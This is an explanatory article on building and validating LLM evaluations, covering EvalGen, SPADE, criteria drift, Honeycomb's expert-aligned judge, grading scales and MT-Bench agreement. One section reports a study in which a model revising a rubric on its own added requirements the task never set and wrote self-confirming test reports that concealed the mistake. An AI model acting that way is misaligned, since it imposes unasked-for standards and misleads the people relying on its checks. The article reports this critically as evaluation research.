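The pass-all rate can be much lower than the pass rates of the individual checks. Suppose a team runs five checks on 100 conversations, and each check fails five of them. The pass-all rate is 95% if every check fails the same five conversations, but 75% if each fails a different five. A team therefore needs to see the separate rates as well. *AI Evals* also suggests grouping checks by theme or severity, for example with one pass-all rate for failures that should stop a release and another for failures the company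 can tolerate. Grouping by severity seems more useful for Rechat, because a single rate counts an email to the wrong client the same as a repeated phone number.

Adding a check can lower the pass-all rate even if the product hasn't changed. *AI Evals* accepts that old and new scores may not be comparable and recommends tracking long-term progress with measures such as the number of active users. For a shorter-term comparison, a team can run the previous version of the product on the new tests.

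Teams also have to decide what to do with a test that always passes. In guidance from September 2026, *AI Evals* says such a test gives no new information and advises making it harder, running it less often or retiring it. Anthropic keeps more of these tests. When an agent passes nearly all the tests in a set meant to measure improvement, they can "graduate" into a regression suite, which the team runs continuously to catch anything that stops working.

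Anthropic's approach suits Rechat better, at least for code checks. Lucy's developers had seen one repair after another break something that used to work, and a pass after each change is useful information to people in that position. *AI Evals* does allow for this, because its advice also depends on what a test costs and how much harm the failure would do. Its examples include these:

| Eval | Current result | Harm from a failure | Suggested schedule |
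|---|---|---|---|
| Code check that the assistant saved a contact correctly | All pass | Medium | Every change |
| Expensive judge of answer quality | All pass | Medium | About every two weeks, or retire it |
| Expensive judge of whether a support agent follows a new refund policy | None pass | Medium | As often as possible |
| Expensive judge of whether a legal assistant reveals confidential information | All pass | High | Before each release |

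These schedules are illustrations, and a team would have to use its own costs. Repeated passes also don't rule out a fault. A fault that appears in 2% of runs has about a 55% chance of not appearing in 30 runs, which may be acceptable if the fault is a repeated phone number but not if it is a leaked legal file.

A test may also pass every time because it no longer works. If Rechat changed the format of its identifiers, the old check would pass every reply, including those containing identifiers in the new format. Before retiring or trusting a test, developers can run it on a fresh example of the failure to confirm that the test fails.

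## EvalGen: how people's criteria change as they grade

Rechat's identifier check has an obvious pass condition, because a reply either contains an identifier or it doesn't. For a quality such as tone, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. A language model can write a test for it, as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge, but the test may contain mistakes, like any other model output. Small changes in the wording of a judge's prompt can also change its verdicts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to check such tests without grading every output by hand.

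EvalGen is an extension to ChainForge, an open-source tool for trying out prompts. The EvalGen paper's lead author, Shreya Shankar, teaches with Husain. When nine developers tried EvalGen, their idea of a good output kept changing as they graded.

### How EvalGen picks its checks

The user starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 suggests yes-or-no criteria based on the prompt, such as a word limit or a positive tone. The user can edit or delete these, add others, and choose code or an LLM judge for each one. The user can also write the criteria manually or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.

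GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, since any one of them may test for the wrong thing or call a function that doesn't exist. EvalGen runs the candidates on the outputs and drops those that crash. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When the user stops grading, EvalGen keeps one candidate per criterion, the one that best matches the grades, and shows the results on a "report card".

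Few people will grade a hundred outputs while they wait, so EvalGen has to choose which ones to show. It estimates how likely each output is to be bad from the checks that the output fails. A check that fails almost everything says little about any one output, so each check counts in proportion to its pass rate, or selectivity:

σ(*e*) = Σ selectivity(*f*) × (1 − *f*(*e*))

Here *f*(*e*) is 1 if output *e* passes check *f* and 0 if it fails. The preprint has *f*(*e*) in place of 1 − *f*(*e*), which contradicts its explanation of the score. If one check passes 95% of outputs and another passes 20%, an output scores 0.95 if it fails only the first and 0.20 if it fails only the second. EvalGen alternates between high-scoring and low-scoring outputs so that the user sees both good and bad ones.

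Shankar and colleagues compared this policy with showing only the highest scores, only the lowest, or a random selection. They used 16 grades and ten trials per policy on two applications. Results from random selection varied widely, and the other three policies matched the full set of human grades better. But those three involve no chance, so their ten trials repeated a single result. Two applications are also a small sample to generalise from.

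### Coverage, false failures and alignment

EvalGen evaluates a set of checks, *F*, by its results on the outputs that the user graded. An output fails *F* if it fails any check in the set.

- Coverage(*F*) = bad outputs that fail *F* / all bad outputs
- False failure rate, FFR(*F*) = good outputs that fail *F* / all good outputs
- Alignment(*F*) = 2 × Coverage × (1 − FFR) / (Coverage + (1 − FFR))

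Coverage is the true positive rate and 1 − FFR is the true negative rate. Alignment is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. A check that fails every output has perfect coverage but an alignment of zero.

The paper calls alignment an F1 score, but F1 combines the true positive rate with precision. Alignment and F1 differ greatly when failures are rare. The judge that caught 8 of 10 failures among 1,010 outputs but raised 50 false alarms has an alignment of 87% and an F1 of 24%.

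Suppose a user grades 16 product descriptions and marks six as bad, four because they mention negative reviews and two because they are too long. For the criterion "no negative reviews", GPT-4 has written three candidates:

| Candidate check | Bad outputs failed (of 6) | Good outputs failed (of 10) | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that searches for words like "disappointed" | 1 | 0 | 17% | 0% | 29% |
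| Judge asked only about negative reviews | 4 | 1 | 67% | 10% | 77% |
| Judge asked whether the description is appealing | 6 | 2 | 100% | 20% | 89% |

EvalGen would choose the third candidate, even with the 20% limit on false failures that the researchers used in their user study. But the second candidate is better. It caught all four descriptions that mention negative reviews, and the only bad outputs it passed were the two long ones, which a word count would catch. If the word count made no mistakes, the two checks together would fail all six bad outputs and one good one. That would give an alignment of 95%, while the third candidate would stay at 89%.

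A thumbs-down doesn't show which criterion the output failed. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that these grades are noisy, and four of their nine participants asked to grade each criterion separately. Separate grading takes longer, but it is probably worth it for any check a team means to keep.

The report card also makes the checks look better than they are, because it scores them on the same grades that EvalGen used to choose them. With five candidates and ten grades, one candidate may match well by chance.

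### The comparison with SPADE

EvalGen builds on an earlier system, *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), which needs less input from people. Shankar, Li and colleagues noticed that developers record their requirements in the changes they make to a prompt. If someone adds "Don't reference race in your answer" to a prompt for film recommendations, they have probably seen an output that mentioned race, or worry about getting one. SPADE has GPT-4 turn the changes between successive versions of a prompt into candidate checks.

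A few changes can produce more than 50 candidate checks, many of them redundant. SPADE uses labelled outputs to find the smallest set of checks that catches enough of the bad outputs without exceeding a limit on false failures. It can also keep a check for a fault that appears in none of the labelled outputs, if no other selected check covers it. On nine applications, with about 75 examples each, SPADE chose 14% fewer checks than simpler selection methods and had a 21% lower false failure rate.

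The EvalGen researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE on two applications, one that extracts facts from 84 doctor-patient conversations and one that writes descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades. EvalGen received only 16 per application, but the researchers also chose its criteria.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
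|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

On the product descriptions, EvalGen caught many more bad outputs than SPADE with fewer than half as many checks. SPADE had written code to look for phrases such as "never order", where EvalGen used a judge. On the medical notes, SPADE added unnecessary checks, including one for a neutral tone.

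The comparison suggests that having a person choose the criteria helps, but the researchers who chose them here had an unusual advantage because they belonged to the team that had graded the outputs. Neither system produced checks that a clinic could rely on. Both missed two-thirds of the bad medical notes, and a common fault in that application was revealing personal information. The product checks wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the outputs and GPT-4 wrote the checks, so current models would probably do better, but a team would still need human grades to find out.

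### What the nine developers did

For the user study, Shankar and colleagues used Twitter to recruit nine people who had built LLM applications at work. Participants tested a prompt that instructed GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. The prompt also instructed the model not to extract hashtags as entities. Participants had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen and talked through what they were doing.

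Six of them asked for suggested criteria right away, one wrote a criterion first, and two began by grading. Eight were pleasantly surprised by the suggestions, and one said they cured "writer's block". But when asked to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the finished checks matched their grades, they gave answers from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

Much of the participants' doubt was about their own grades. They said "I guess" as they clicked, and some went back to change earlier verdicts. They worked out the criteria they needed for grading by doing the grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting change in standards "criteria drift".

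Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, as reviewers do in error analysis. Five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants required the entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

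Hashtags also caused a problem. Some outputs listed "#Nike" and others "Nike", and one participant began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the name appeared in the tweet only as a hashtag. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Of two others who had already decided, one rejected "Nike" and the other accepted it. EvalGen gave both the same code check, which looked for the # character. This worked for the participant who accepted "Nike", but the other couldn't have got a suitable check by grading more outputs, because all the candidate checks interpreted the hashtag rule the same way.

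Some of these changes are more welcome than others. The hashtag question exposed a gap in the prompt that someone had to fill. The relaxed proper-noun rule is harder to assess. The original rule may have been too strict, or the participants may have lowered their standards to what GPT-3.5-Turbo could manage, in which case the new rule would be too lenient for a better model. A team can ask whether the people who use the product would accept the outputs that the new rule lets through.

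### What happens to the old labels

When a reviewer's standard changes, the old labels can make a good judge look bad. Suppose a reviewer marks ten outputs as bad under the strict proper-noun rule, then relaxes the rule so that six of them would pass. A judge that applies the new rule perfectly will flag only the other four. Measured against the old labels, its true positive rate is 40%, and a developer might waste days correcting the judge.

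One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. This keeps the labels consistent, but they no longer record what the person thinks.

Shankar and colleagues suggest having users reassess outputs after the criteria change. This needn't mean regrading everything. If a rule is relaxed, the reviewer has to reread only the outputs marked bad, because the change can only turn failures into passes. Adding a criterion has the opposite effect, so only the outputs marked good need another look. Recording which version of the rubric each label followed makes this easy to organise.

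The researchers doubt that the participants' standards would have settled with another hour or two, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs would keep arriving. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier rulings left open.

A 40-minute study can't show whether people's standards eventually settle, because no one graded again a week later. They probably settle well enough for one version of a product, as they do for a teacher who adjusts a marking scheme while grading an exam and then rechecks the first few papers. But unlike the teacher, who has a fixed pile of papers, a product team gets new kinds of output whenever it changes the model or the prompt, and may have to reconsider criteria it had already settled.

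### When to write the rubric

If criteria depend on the outputs, a rubric written before anyone has read an output will be incomplete. One participant who had started from the suggested criteria regretted it and told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first." Another chose to grade first because it seemed to need the least thought, but then found rules that weren't in the prompt.

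This evidence is weak, because only two people graded first, both by choice, and nobody measured whether their checks were better as a result. But reading 20 outputs takes minutes, and an incomplete rubric can spoil a hundred labels. A sensible order is to start with the constraints known in advance, read a few dozen outputs, draft the rest of the rubric, and expect to revise it during the first round of grading. The rubric should then stay fixed while the team compares two versions of the product, because otherwise a change in the score could come from the rubric.

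### Letting a model revise the rubric

Two experiments from October 2026 show how using a language model to look for gaps and ambiguities in a rubric can go wrong. The approach is tempting because revising a rubric is tedious.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used disagreement between judges to find unclear wording. Five LLM judges scored a sample of items, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most, without seeing any human labels. On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, the judges then agreed with one another more. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose by 0.069 from 0.577. Their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

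Han and Kim explain that a model without labels has no information about which reading of an ambiguous clause the experts intended. For example, an editor could change "no hashtags" to "reject any name taken from a hashtag". All five judges would then agree on failing "Nike", even if users would be happy with it. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses and human labels to decide what they should mean.

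In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had models revise rubrics over several rounds for grading reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. The researchers had planted both the weaknesses and the reports' mistakes, so they knew which reports were correct. A hand-written rubric passed 97% of the correct reports. After Claude Opus 5.5 had reviewed it four times for gaps and ambiguities, the revised version passed 6% in one run and 11% in another.

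The model had added requirements that weren't in the task, most often for advice on fixing the weaknesses. The longer rubrics caught more omissions that the original author hadn't foreseen, but they were no use because they failed nearly every correct report.

Labels from outside the model worked much better. A rubric that Opus drafted alone passed only 6% of correct reports. The researchers then showed Opus 36 reports marked pass or fail. After one revision, the rubric passed between 81% and 83% of correct reports and still caught everything it had caught before. Opus learned from the labels that advice was optional. It also added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness.

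Further review without labels undid part of this. Opus deleted the open question in nearly every system, in one case calling it "vague". The share of unforeseen omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and to 8% in another.

Asgari and colleagues also had the model write its own test reports. The judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of 72 reports in every round, but the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports. The model had put the unnecessary advice into every report written to pass, so the tests could not reveal the mistake.

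The researchers therefore recommend blocking automatic revision of checks that come from people or labels, and testing other changes on labelled examples. In the security task, this kept nine of ten rubrics within five percentage points of their starting quality. The experiment used only Claude models as judges and revisers, but self-review also made rubrics worse on two datasets with human labels.

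The correct answers stayed the same in all these tests. EvalGen's participants changed their minds about which answers were correct, so a frozen check could preserve a rule that its author has dropped. It makes sense to stop a model from rewriting checks unsupervised, but people still need to be able to change them.

Even a justified edit may not have the intended effect on the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of grading criteria for medical conversations and left the responses unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 17% of one model's responses and 32% of another's. A small model had written the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty. Asgari and colleagues, however, found their judges far more sensitive to a rubric's content. A team can check how its own judge behaves by rerunning it on labelled outputs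 after each edit.

### Learning the criteria from grades

A team could also infer the criteria from people's ratings instead of writing them itself. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a task description and fewer than 100 ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A model writes 17 candidate judges, and the system can add existing measures from a bank of 48. It keeps the 30 that seem most relevant, runs them on the rated outputs, and uses a regression to choose about five and weight them so that the combined score predicts the ratings.

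One test used EvalGen's 100 product descriptions. The combined score's ranking had a correlation of 0.38 with the human grades, which was clearly better than the 0.27 for a plain LLM judge using the same model, but still weak. Three of the five measures the method chose covered prohibited content, tone, and search-engine optimisation, all of which the prompt already mentioned. The other two were general judges that the system had tuned on graded examples. On this task, the method showed little sign of finding criteria that people hold but haven't put into words.

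On three larger datasets, results stopped improving after about 80 ratings. This suggests that about 80 ratings are enough for the method when standards are stable, but it doesn't show that people's standards settle by then. If a reviewer relaxed a rule halfway through, the regression would fit a compromise between the old standard and the new one.

With few ratings, the regression can also pick up accidental patterns. Ryan and colleagues advise having an expert remove measures that make no sense, and their system warns users when the match with human ratings could be due to chance. They found that measures built with one model worked less well when another model ran them, so a team that changes its judge model should rerun the whole process.

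## Honeycomb: building an LLM judge from one expert's verdicts

From ratings alone, a model can learn which outputs a person rejects, but not why. At Honeycomb, an expert also wrote down his reasons, which were included in the prompt of an LLM judge.

Honeycomb makes software that shows engineers what their live systems are doing. A customer's systems send it a record of each event, such as a web request, and engineers query the records to learn, for example, which pages load slowly. New customers often find the queries hard to write. In May 2023 the company launched Query Assistant, which turns a plain-English request into a query and runs it. *Observability, Meet Natural Language Querying with Query Assistant* gives the example "slow endpoints by status code", where an endpoint is an address where a service receives requests.

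At first the team measured only whether the assistant produced a query that would run, as Phillip Carter, the product manager who worked on it with Husain, explains in o11ycast's *Ep. #79, AI and Otel*. Many of the queries that didn't run had simple faults. The model often asked for a count of distinct values in two columns at once, which Honeycomb doesn't allow, so the team added code that dropped one of the columns.

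But a query can run and still be unhelpful. Honeycomb had tuned the assistant to produce "useful" queries, which it called "a very loose term" in its launch post. Whether a query was useful also depended on what the company wanted from the feature. According to Honeycomb's *So We Shipped an AI Product. Did it Work?* (2023), the assistant often groups results in several ways on purpose, to show new users how flexible the queries are. A reviewer who didn't know this might mark the extra groupings as mistakes.

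Husain and Carter later explored fine-tuning a model for the assistant, which required telling good queries from merely valid ones. They built a judge to do this, using Carter's verdicts as the standard.

### What the judge's prompt contained

Husain published the prompt in hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*. It has five parts:

1. a role, as an expert evaluator of Honeycomb queries
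2. a description of the query language
3. guidelines for evaluating queries
4. three example evaluations with Carter's critiques
5. the new request and query, with an instruction to write a critique first and then a verdict

The examples take up most of the published text. ("Trace" has its older meaning here, the record of one request as it passes through a customer's software.)

| Request | What the query did | Verdict | Carter's critique, in short |
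|---|---|---|---|
| "show me traces where ip is 10.0.2.90" | Counted the records with that address, grouped by trace | Good | It meets the request without adding anything unnecessary |
| "show me slowest trace" | Found the longest duration | Bad | It doesn't group by trace, so it shows the maximum duration over time and not the slowest trace |
| "count window-hash where window-hash exists per hour" | Counted over the last 3,600 seconds | Bad | One hour of data can't show an hourly pattern, which needs at least 36,000 seconds |

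The third example shows why the critiques matter. A model given only the word "bad" could conclude that the query counted the wrong thing or lacked a filter. The critique explains why the time range is wrong, and the judge can apply that reason to other requests. For example, someone who asks for errors per day also needs more than one day of data.

Husain reports that example critiques often raise agreement between judge and expert by 15–20%, but he gives no data for this and doesn't say whether he means percentage points. The judge is told to write its critique before its verdict. Because a model generates text in order, this lets it use the critique to reach a verdict rather than to defend one it has already given.

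According to the guide on hamel.dev, writing critiques that are too short is a common mistake. But long critiques can be confusing too, as two of the guide's own samples show. In one, an assistant cancels a flight without asking for confirmation. In the other, an assistant asks for an account number before checking the user's identity. Both critiques describe the error as a "critical oversight", yet the first reply passes because the assistant did what the user asked, and the second fails. Both verdicts are defensible, but the samples don't show an LLM judge when a critical oversight is bad enough to fail a reply.

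The examples also need variety. Carter's first critique praises a query for having no "additional complexities". A judge given only that example might reject the extra groupings that Honeycomb wanted.

### Three rounds with Carter

Every few days, Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet with 25 to 50 queries to grade. Each row held the request, the query, and the judge's critique and verdict. Carter added his own critique and verdict, and the query he would have wanted. Husain then read the rows where Carter and the judge disagreed, revised the prompt by hand and ran the judge again. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed on more than 90% of the queries.

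Husain doesn't say how many queries that figure covers. If the last batch had 50 and the two agreed on 46, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 81% and 97%.

The spreadsheet also let Carter see the judge's verdict and reasons while he was deciding on his own verdict, and they influenced him. Reading the judge's critiques, he said, "made me realize I wasn't being consistent" on some edge cases. This was useful to Honeycomb because it gave Carter a clearer standard, but it means the 90% agreement doesn't show how far the judge moved towards Carter and how far he moved towards the judge. A team can avoid this by hiding the judge's column until the expert has finished grading, then showing it for the discussion.

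Husain later added a warning to both of his accounts. He had used raw agreement only because about half the queries in the dataset were failures, and he now advises against it where one verdict is much more common than the other. The reason is easy to see if you write *p* for the share of failures:

agreement = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × TNR

When *p* is 50%, agreement is the average of TPR and TNR, so 90% agreement guarantees that both are at least 80%. When *p* is 10%, a judge can reach 90% agreement with a TPR of zero. The Honeycomb figure is therefore better evidence than it would be for most products, where failures are rarer. In his warning, Husain recommends replacing agreement with precision and recall, while *AI Evals* now uses TPR and TNR.

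### The current procedure

Carter's judge rated each query good or bad overall. *AI Evals* now recommends a separate judge for each failure mode, so Honeycomb might have one for missing groupings and another for unsuitable time ranges. If the time-range judge began to flag more queries after a change to the assistant, the developers would know what to fix. With a single overall verdict, somebody would have to read the critiques to find out.

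Separate judges need more labels, because the recommended 100 to 200 applies to each failure mode. The work doesn't have to double, though, because an expert can mark a query for both faults after reading it once. The same 200 queries can serve both judges if each fault is common enough.

The team then divides the labelled examples into three sets. The table shows one division within the recommended ranges for 200 examples, half of them failures.

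| Set | Recommended share | Examples | Failures | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10–20% | 20 | 10 | Source of examples for the judge's prompt |
| Development | 40–45% | 90 | 45 | Comparing verdicts and revising the prompt, as often as necessary |
| Test | 40–45% | 90 | 45 | One final check after all changes |

The training set has to be separate because a judge that has seen Carter's verdict on a query in its prompt can repeat it. The test set is needed because each time developers change the prompt after reading a disagreement, they add information about that example to the prompt, even if its text never appears there.

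Suppose the judge passes the hourly count that Carter failed. A developer could add the rule "a count per hour needs at least 36,000 seconds". The judge would then get that example right but would still pass a count per day that covered a single day. The rule "the time range should cover several of the intervals requested" would handle both. After 20 narrow rules like the first, the judge may overfit, scoring very well on the development set and badly on new queries.

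It shows up as a test score well below the development score, though small samples can produce a gap by chance. If the judge catches 42 of 45 failures in development and 38 of 45 in the test, the drop from 93% to 84% could easily be due to chance. A drop to 30 of 45 would be a clear warning. The team should then revise the instructions and examples and use a new test set for the next final check, because the old one has now influenced its decisions. With the split above, that means another 90 labels.

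The lower end of the recommended range, 100 labels, seems too low for this procedure. *AI Evals* also recommends having 30 to 50 failures, and as many passes, in both the development set and the test set where possible. If half of the 100 labels were failures, each set would hold at most 23 failures. Reaching 30 in each set would take about 135 labels at the same failure rate.

How good the judge has to be is partly a choice. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for coding agents from Husain's collection, tells the agent to keep revising the judge until TPR and TNR both exceed 90% on the development set. With 45 failures, the judge could miss at most four. *AI Evals* bases the target on the consequences of each kind of mistake instead of a fixed number. That is the better rule, because a judge used to choose between two prompts can make errors that would be unacceptable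 in one that blocks a release.

### When the judge and the expert keep disagreeing

Some judges don't improve no matter how often developers rewrite the prompt. *AI Evals* and the older guide name several causes, and the four most common need different fixes. The Honeycomb examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The judge passes a query that uses the wrong column, because it doesn't know which columns the customer has | Add the list of columns to the prompt |
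| Vague criteria | The judge accepts three hours of data for an hourly pattern and the expert doesn't | Write a rule, or add a borderline case as an example |
| Bad labels | The expert failed one ungrouped query and passed another just like it | Have the expert grade both again |
| Too many failures in one judge | The judge notices a missing grouping and overlooks the time range in the same query | Build a judge for each fault |

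Missing context may have affected the real judge's verdicts. The published prompt has places for the query language, the guidelines, the request and the query, but none for the customer's columns. Honeycomb warned at launch that the assistant sometimes missed the right column in large datasets. Unless the guidelines covered this, the judge could not catch such a mistake, while Carter could look up the data.

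One way to tell the causes apart is to give the expert exactly the text that the judge received. If the expert can't reach a verdict from it, the context is incomplete or the criterion is unclear. If the expert reverses the original verdict, the label was wrong. If the expert confirms the verdict without difficulty, the fault is probably in the prompt's wording or the model.

Irrelevant context can distract a judge. *AI Evals* advises giving each judge only the parts of the trace that its failure mode requires. To test whether a piece of information helps, a team can remove it and run the judge on the development set again. If the rates stay the same or improve, the team can leave it out.

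*AI Evals* suggests starting with a powerful model for the judge, then trying cheaper ones once the prompt works and measuring how much accuracy they lose. The judge can use the same model as the application. Models are somewhat biased towards their own outputs, but Husain and Shankar have usually managed to align the judge anyway on a narrow pass/fail question, and the test set would show if the judge was too lenient.

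Husain's advice on automatic tuning has changed. In the older guide he adjusted prompts by hand and had little luck with prompt optimisers. *AI Evals* now accepts tools such as GEPA, but only after a person has inspected some of the disagreements. GEPA tries changes to a prompt and measures whether they bring the judge closer to the labels. The inspection comes first because an optimiser treats every label as correct, including any that follow a standard the expert has since dropped.

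Sometimes the problem is the product or unrealistic expectations. The guide on hamel.dev describes a chatbot that promises to do anything a user wants, so even an expert can't be sure what a good answer is. In such cases Husain relies more on human review, and the measured rates at least show how far to trust the judge.

### Pass or fail, or a score

Carter could give only two verdicts, pass or fail. *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (hamel.dev, 2025) argues against scales because raters differ over what separates a 3 from a 4, choose the middle to avoid a hard decision, and take longer. Husain adds that a company with a 1–5 scale ends up choosing a cutoff for "good enough" anyway. Many teams use such a scale because it seems to carry more information. With pass/fail verdicts, the detail that a scale might capture goes into the critique or into several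 separate checks. For instance, an answer that should include five facts can have a check for each.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) seems to point the other way. It found that people and models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales. The tasks ranged from rating the similarity of two sentences to rating the quality of a summary. For each item, the researchers averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately, then compared the two averages using the intraclass correlation. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and the value falls when two raters give different scores, even if they rank the items in the same order.

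| Scale | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 |

The study had no pass/fail condition, so it can't show that 0–5 is better than a binary verdict. Its 0–5 scale also differs from the one Husain criticises, because raters could use fractions, such as 3.5 when torn between a 3 and a 4. The researchers varied the range of the numbers but not how many choices a rater had.

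The type of task made more difference than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for sentence similarity but only 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for open-ended conversation, which is closer to what most LLM applications produce. The 0–5 scale gave the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks. The averages also overstate the agreement to expect from a single judge. Against the students' average on the 0–5 scale, individual models ranged from 0.596 for a small Mistral model to 0.816 for GPT-4o. A product team would also usually have one expert instead of twelve students.

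Another difference is that Li and colleagues measured how close the scores were, while a team that has to act on a verdict needs to know whether the judge and the expert fall on the same side of the cutoff. Suppose outputs scoring below 3 are rejected. If the expert gives 2.9 and the judge 3.1, the scores nearly match but lead to different decisions, whereas scores of 0.5 and 2.5 are far apart but both lead to rejection. The average gap between people and models was about 0.55 points on the 0–5 scale, enough to change the decision on many outputs near the cutoff.

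Sources disagree about which scale gives more consistent ratings. Husain and Shankar maintain that binary labels do, but Li and colleagues cite earlier research on human ratings of generated text in which finer scales tended to give more consistent ratings than coarse or binary ones. Instacart tried both binary scoring and a 1–10 scale with a judge for its support chatbot and found binary scoring more consistent and closer to human judgment, according to a passage that sysdesign-wiki's *Binary vs. graded LLM scoring* quotes without figures. Which scale is more consistent probably depends on whether the question has two natural answers, as "Does the query group by trace?" does and "How good is this summary?" does not.

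Husain and Shankar's weakest argument is that rating scales need larger samples than pass/fail verdicts to detect a difference. This can be true if raters use the scale erratically, but if they use it reliably, a score keeps information that a pass/fail verdict loses. If scores follow a bell curve, a team that converts them to pass/fail at the midpoint needs about 57% more examples to detect the same small improvement.

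Binary labels still make sense for a judge of one failure mode, because an engineer can act on them and because TPR and TNR require them. But the judge itself can output a score, such as 0 to 5. A team could compare these scores with the expert's pass/fail labels on the development set and choose the cutoff that best balances missed failures against false alarms. They could then use the test set to check whether the cutoff holds up on new examples.

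### The limits of one expert

Husain calls the person in Carter's position the principal domain expert, and *AI Evals* uses the term "benevolent dictator". Having only one expert avoids arguments over labels and gives the judge a single standard to learn. An expert who has shaped the judge is also more likely to accept its results. *AI Evals* says that if a team needs five experts to judge one interaction, the product may be too broad in scope.

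Carter's experience supports only part of this. Relying on a single expert avoids disagreement between people, but Carter found that he had disagreed with himself. A team can measure this by having the expert grade 50 old examples again without seeing the first verdicts. If 10% of the verdicts change, a judge that matched the first set perfectly would match the second only 90% of the time, so there would be little point in requiring 95% agreement.

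The larger risk is that the expert's standard differs from the users', which the judge's agreement with Carter, however high, couldn't reveal. Honeycomb's staff knew the product very well but didn't foresee how customers would use the assistant. Some customers pasted in a formula from a different part of the product, which Honeycomb said made "absolutely no sense to us". The assistant produced a query that ran, and sometimes the customer marked it as helpful. An expert might well have failed that row because the request looked meaningless. Another customer, Intercom, sent detailed feedback on where the queries fell short, which Honeycomb used to improve how the assistant handled unusual column names.

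Husain has taken different positions on relying on one expert. In his guide on hamel.dev, he writes that a team can't please everyone and that the principal expert's satisfaction is what counts. Five months later, in his field guide, he praised teams that reconcile the criteria of different stakeholders "rather than imposing a single standard". In the earlier guide, he adds that if the expert is a company leader, the team should regularly check that person's assumptions against feedback from real users, but there is no good reason to limit that check to leaders.

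A second reviewer is another inexpensive safeguard. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* treats disagreement between experts as a sign that the rubric needs work. One designer may take "playful" to mean creative language and another bright colours, and a judge can't satisfy both. With a single expert, the rubric could leave "playful" undefined for months without anyone noticing.

When a product does need several annotators, *AI Evals* has them label the same examples separately, discuss their differences, add a rule for each disputed case and relabel the examples it affects. A domain expert settles any remaining disagreements. A small team could do this once, with a second person labelling about 50 of the expert's examples before the judge is built. The expert would still make the final decisions, so the labels would stay consistent. At Honeycomb, a new user would have been a good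 choice for the second person, since Query Assistant was meant for new users.

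## MT-Bench: what an agreement figure does and does not show

Checking a judge against an expert, as Honeycomb did, takes the expert's time, so a team might rely on published results instead. The best-known result comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that LLM judges agree with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another.

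### How the 2023 study counted agreement

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up. In one example, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. They paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare two anonymous answers at a time and either pick the better one or declare a tie. This produced about 3,000 votes.

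GPT-4 judged the same answers. It saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and an answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times. If the two verdicts conflicted, the researchers recorded a tie. These are the results for the first question in each conversation:

| Raters | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two raters voting at random | 33% | 50% |

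The best-known agreement figure excludes ties, so it covers only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4's judgment and a person's. Across all 1,343, the two picked the same winner about 54% of the time and both declared a tie about 12% of the time.

Leaving out ties is reasonable when ranking chatbots over thousands of votes. But it also removes the pairs on which GPT-4 gave contradictory verdicts, so the agreement figure leaves out some of the judge's failures. A product team can't leave out conversations that are hard for its judge to grade.

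Agreement also depends on which models the judge compares. With ties excluded, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A team comparing two versions of the same prompt will usually see agreement nearer the lower end.

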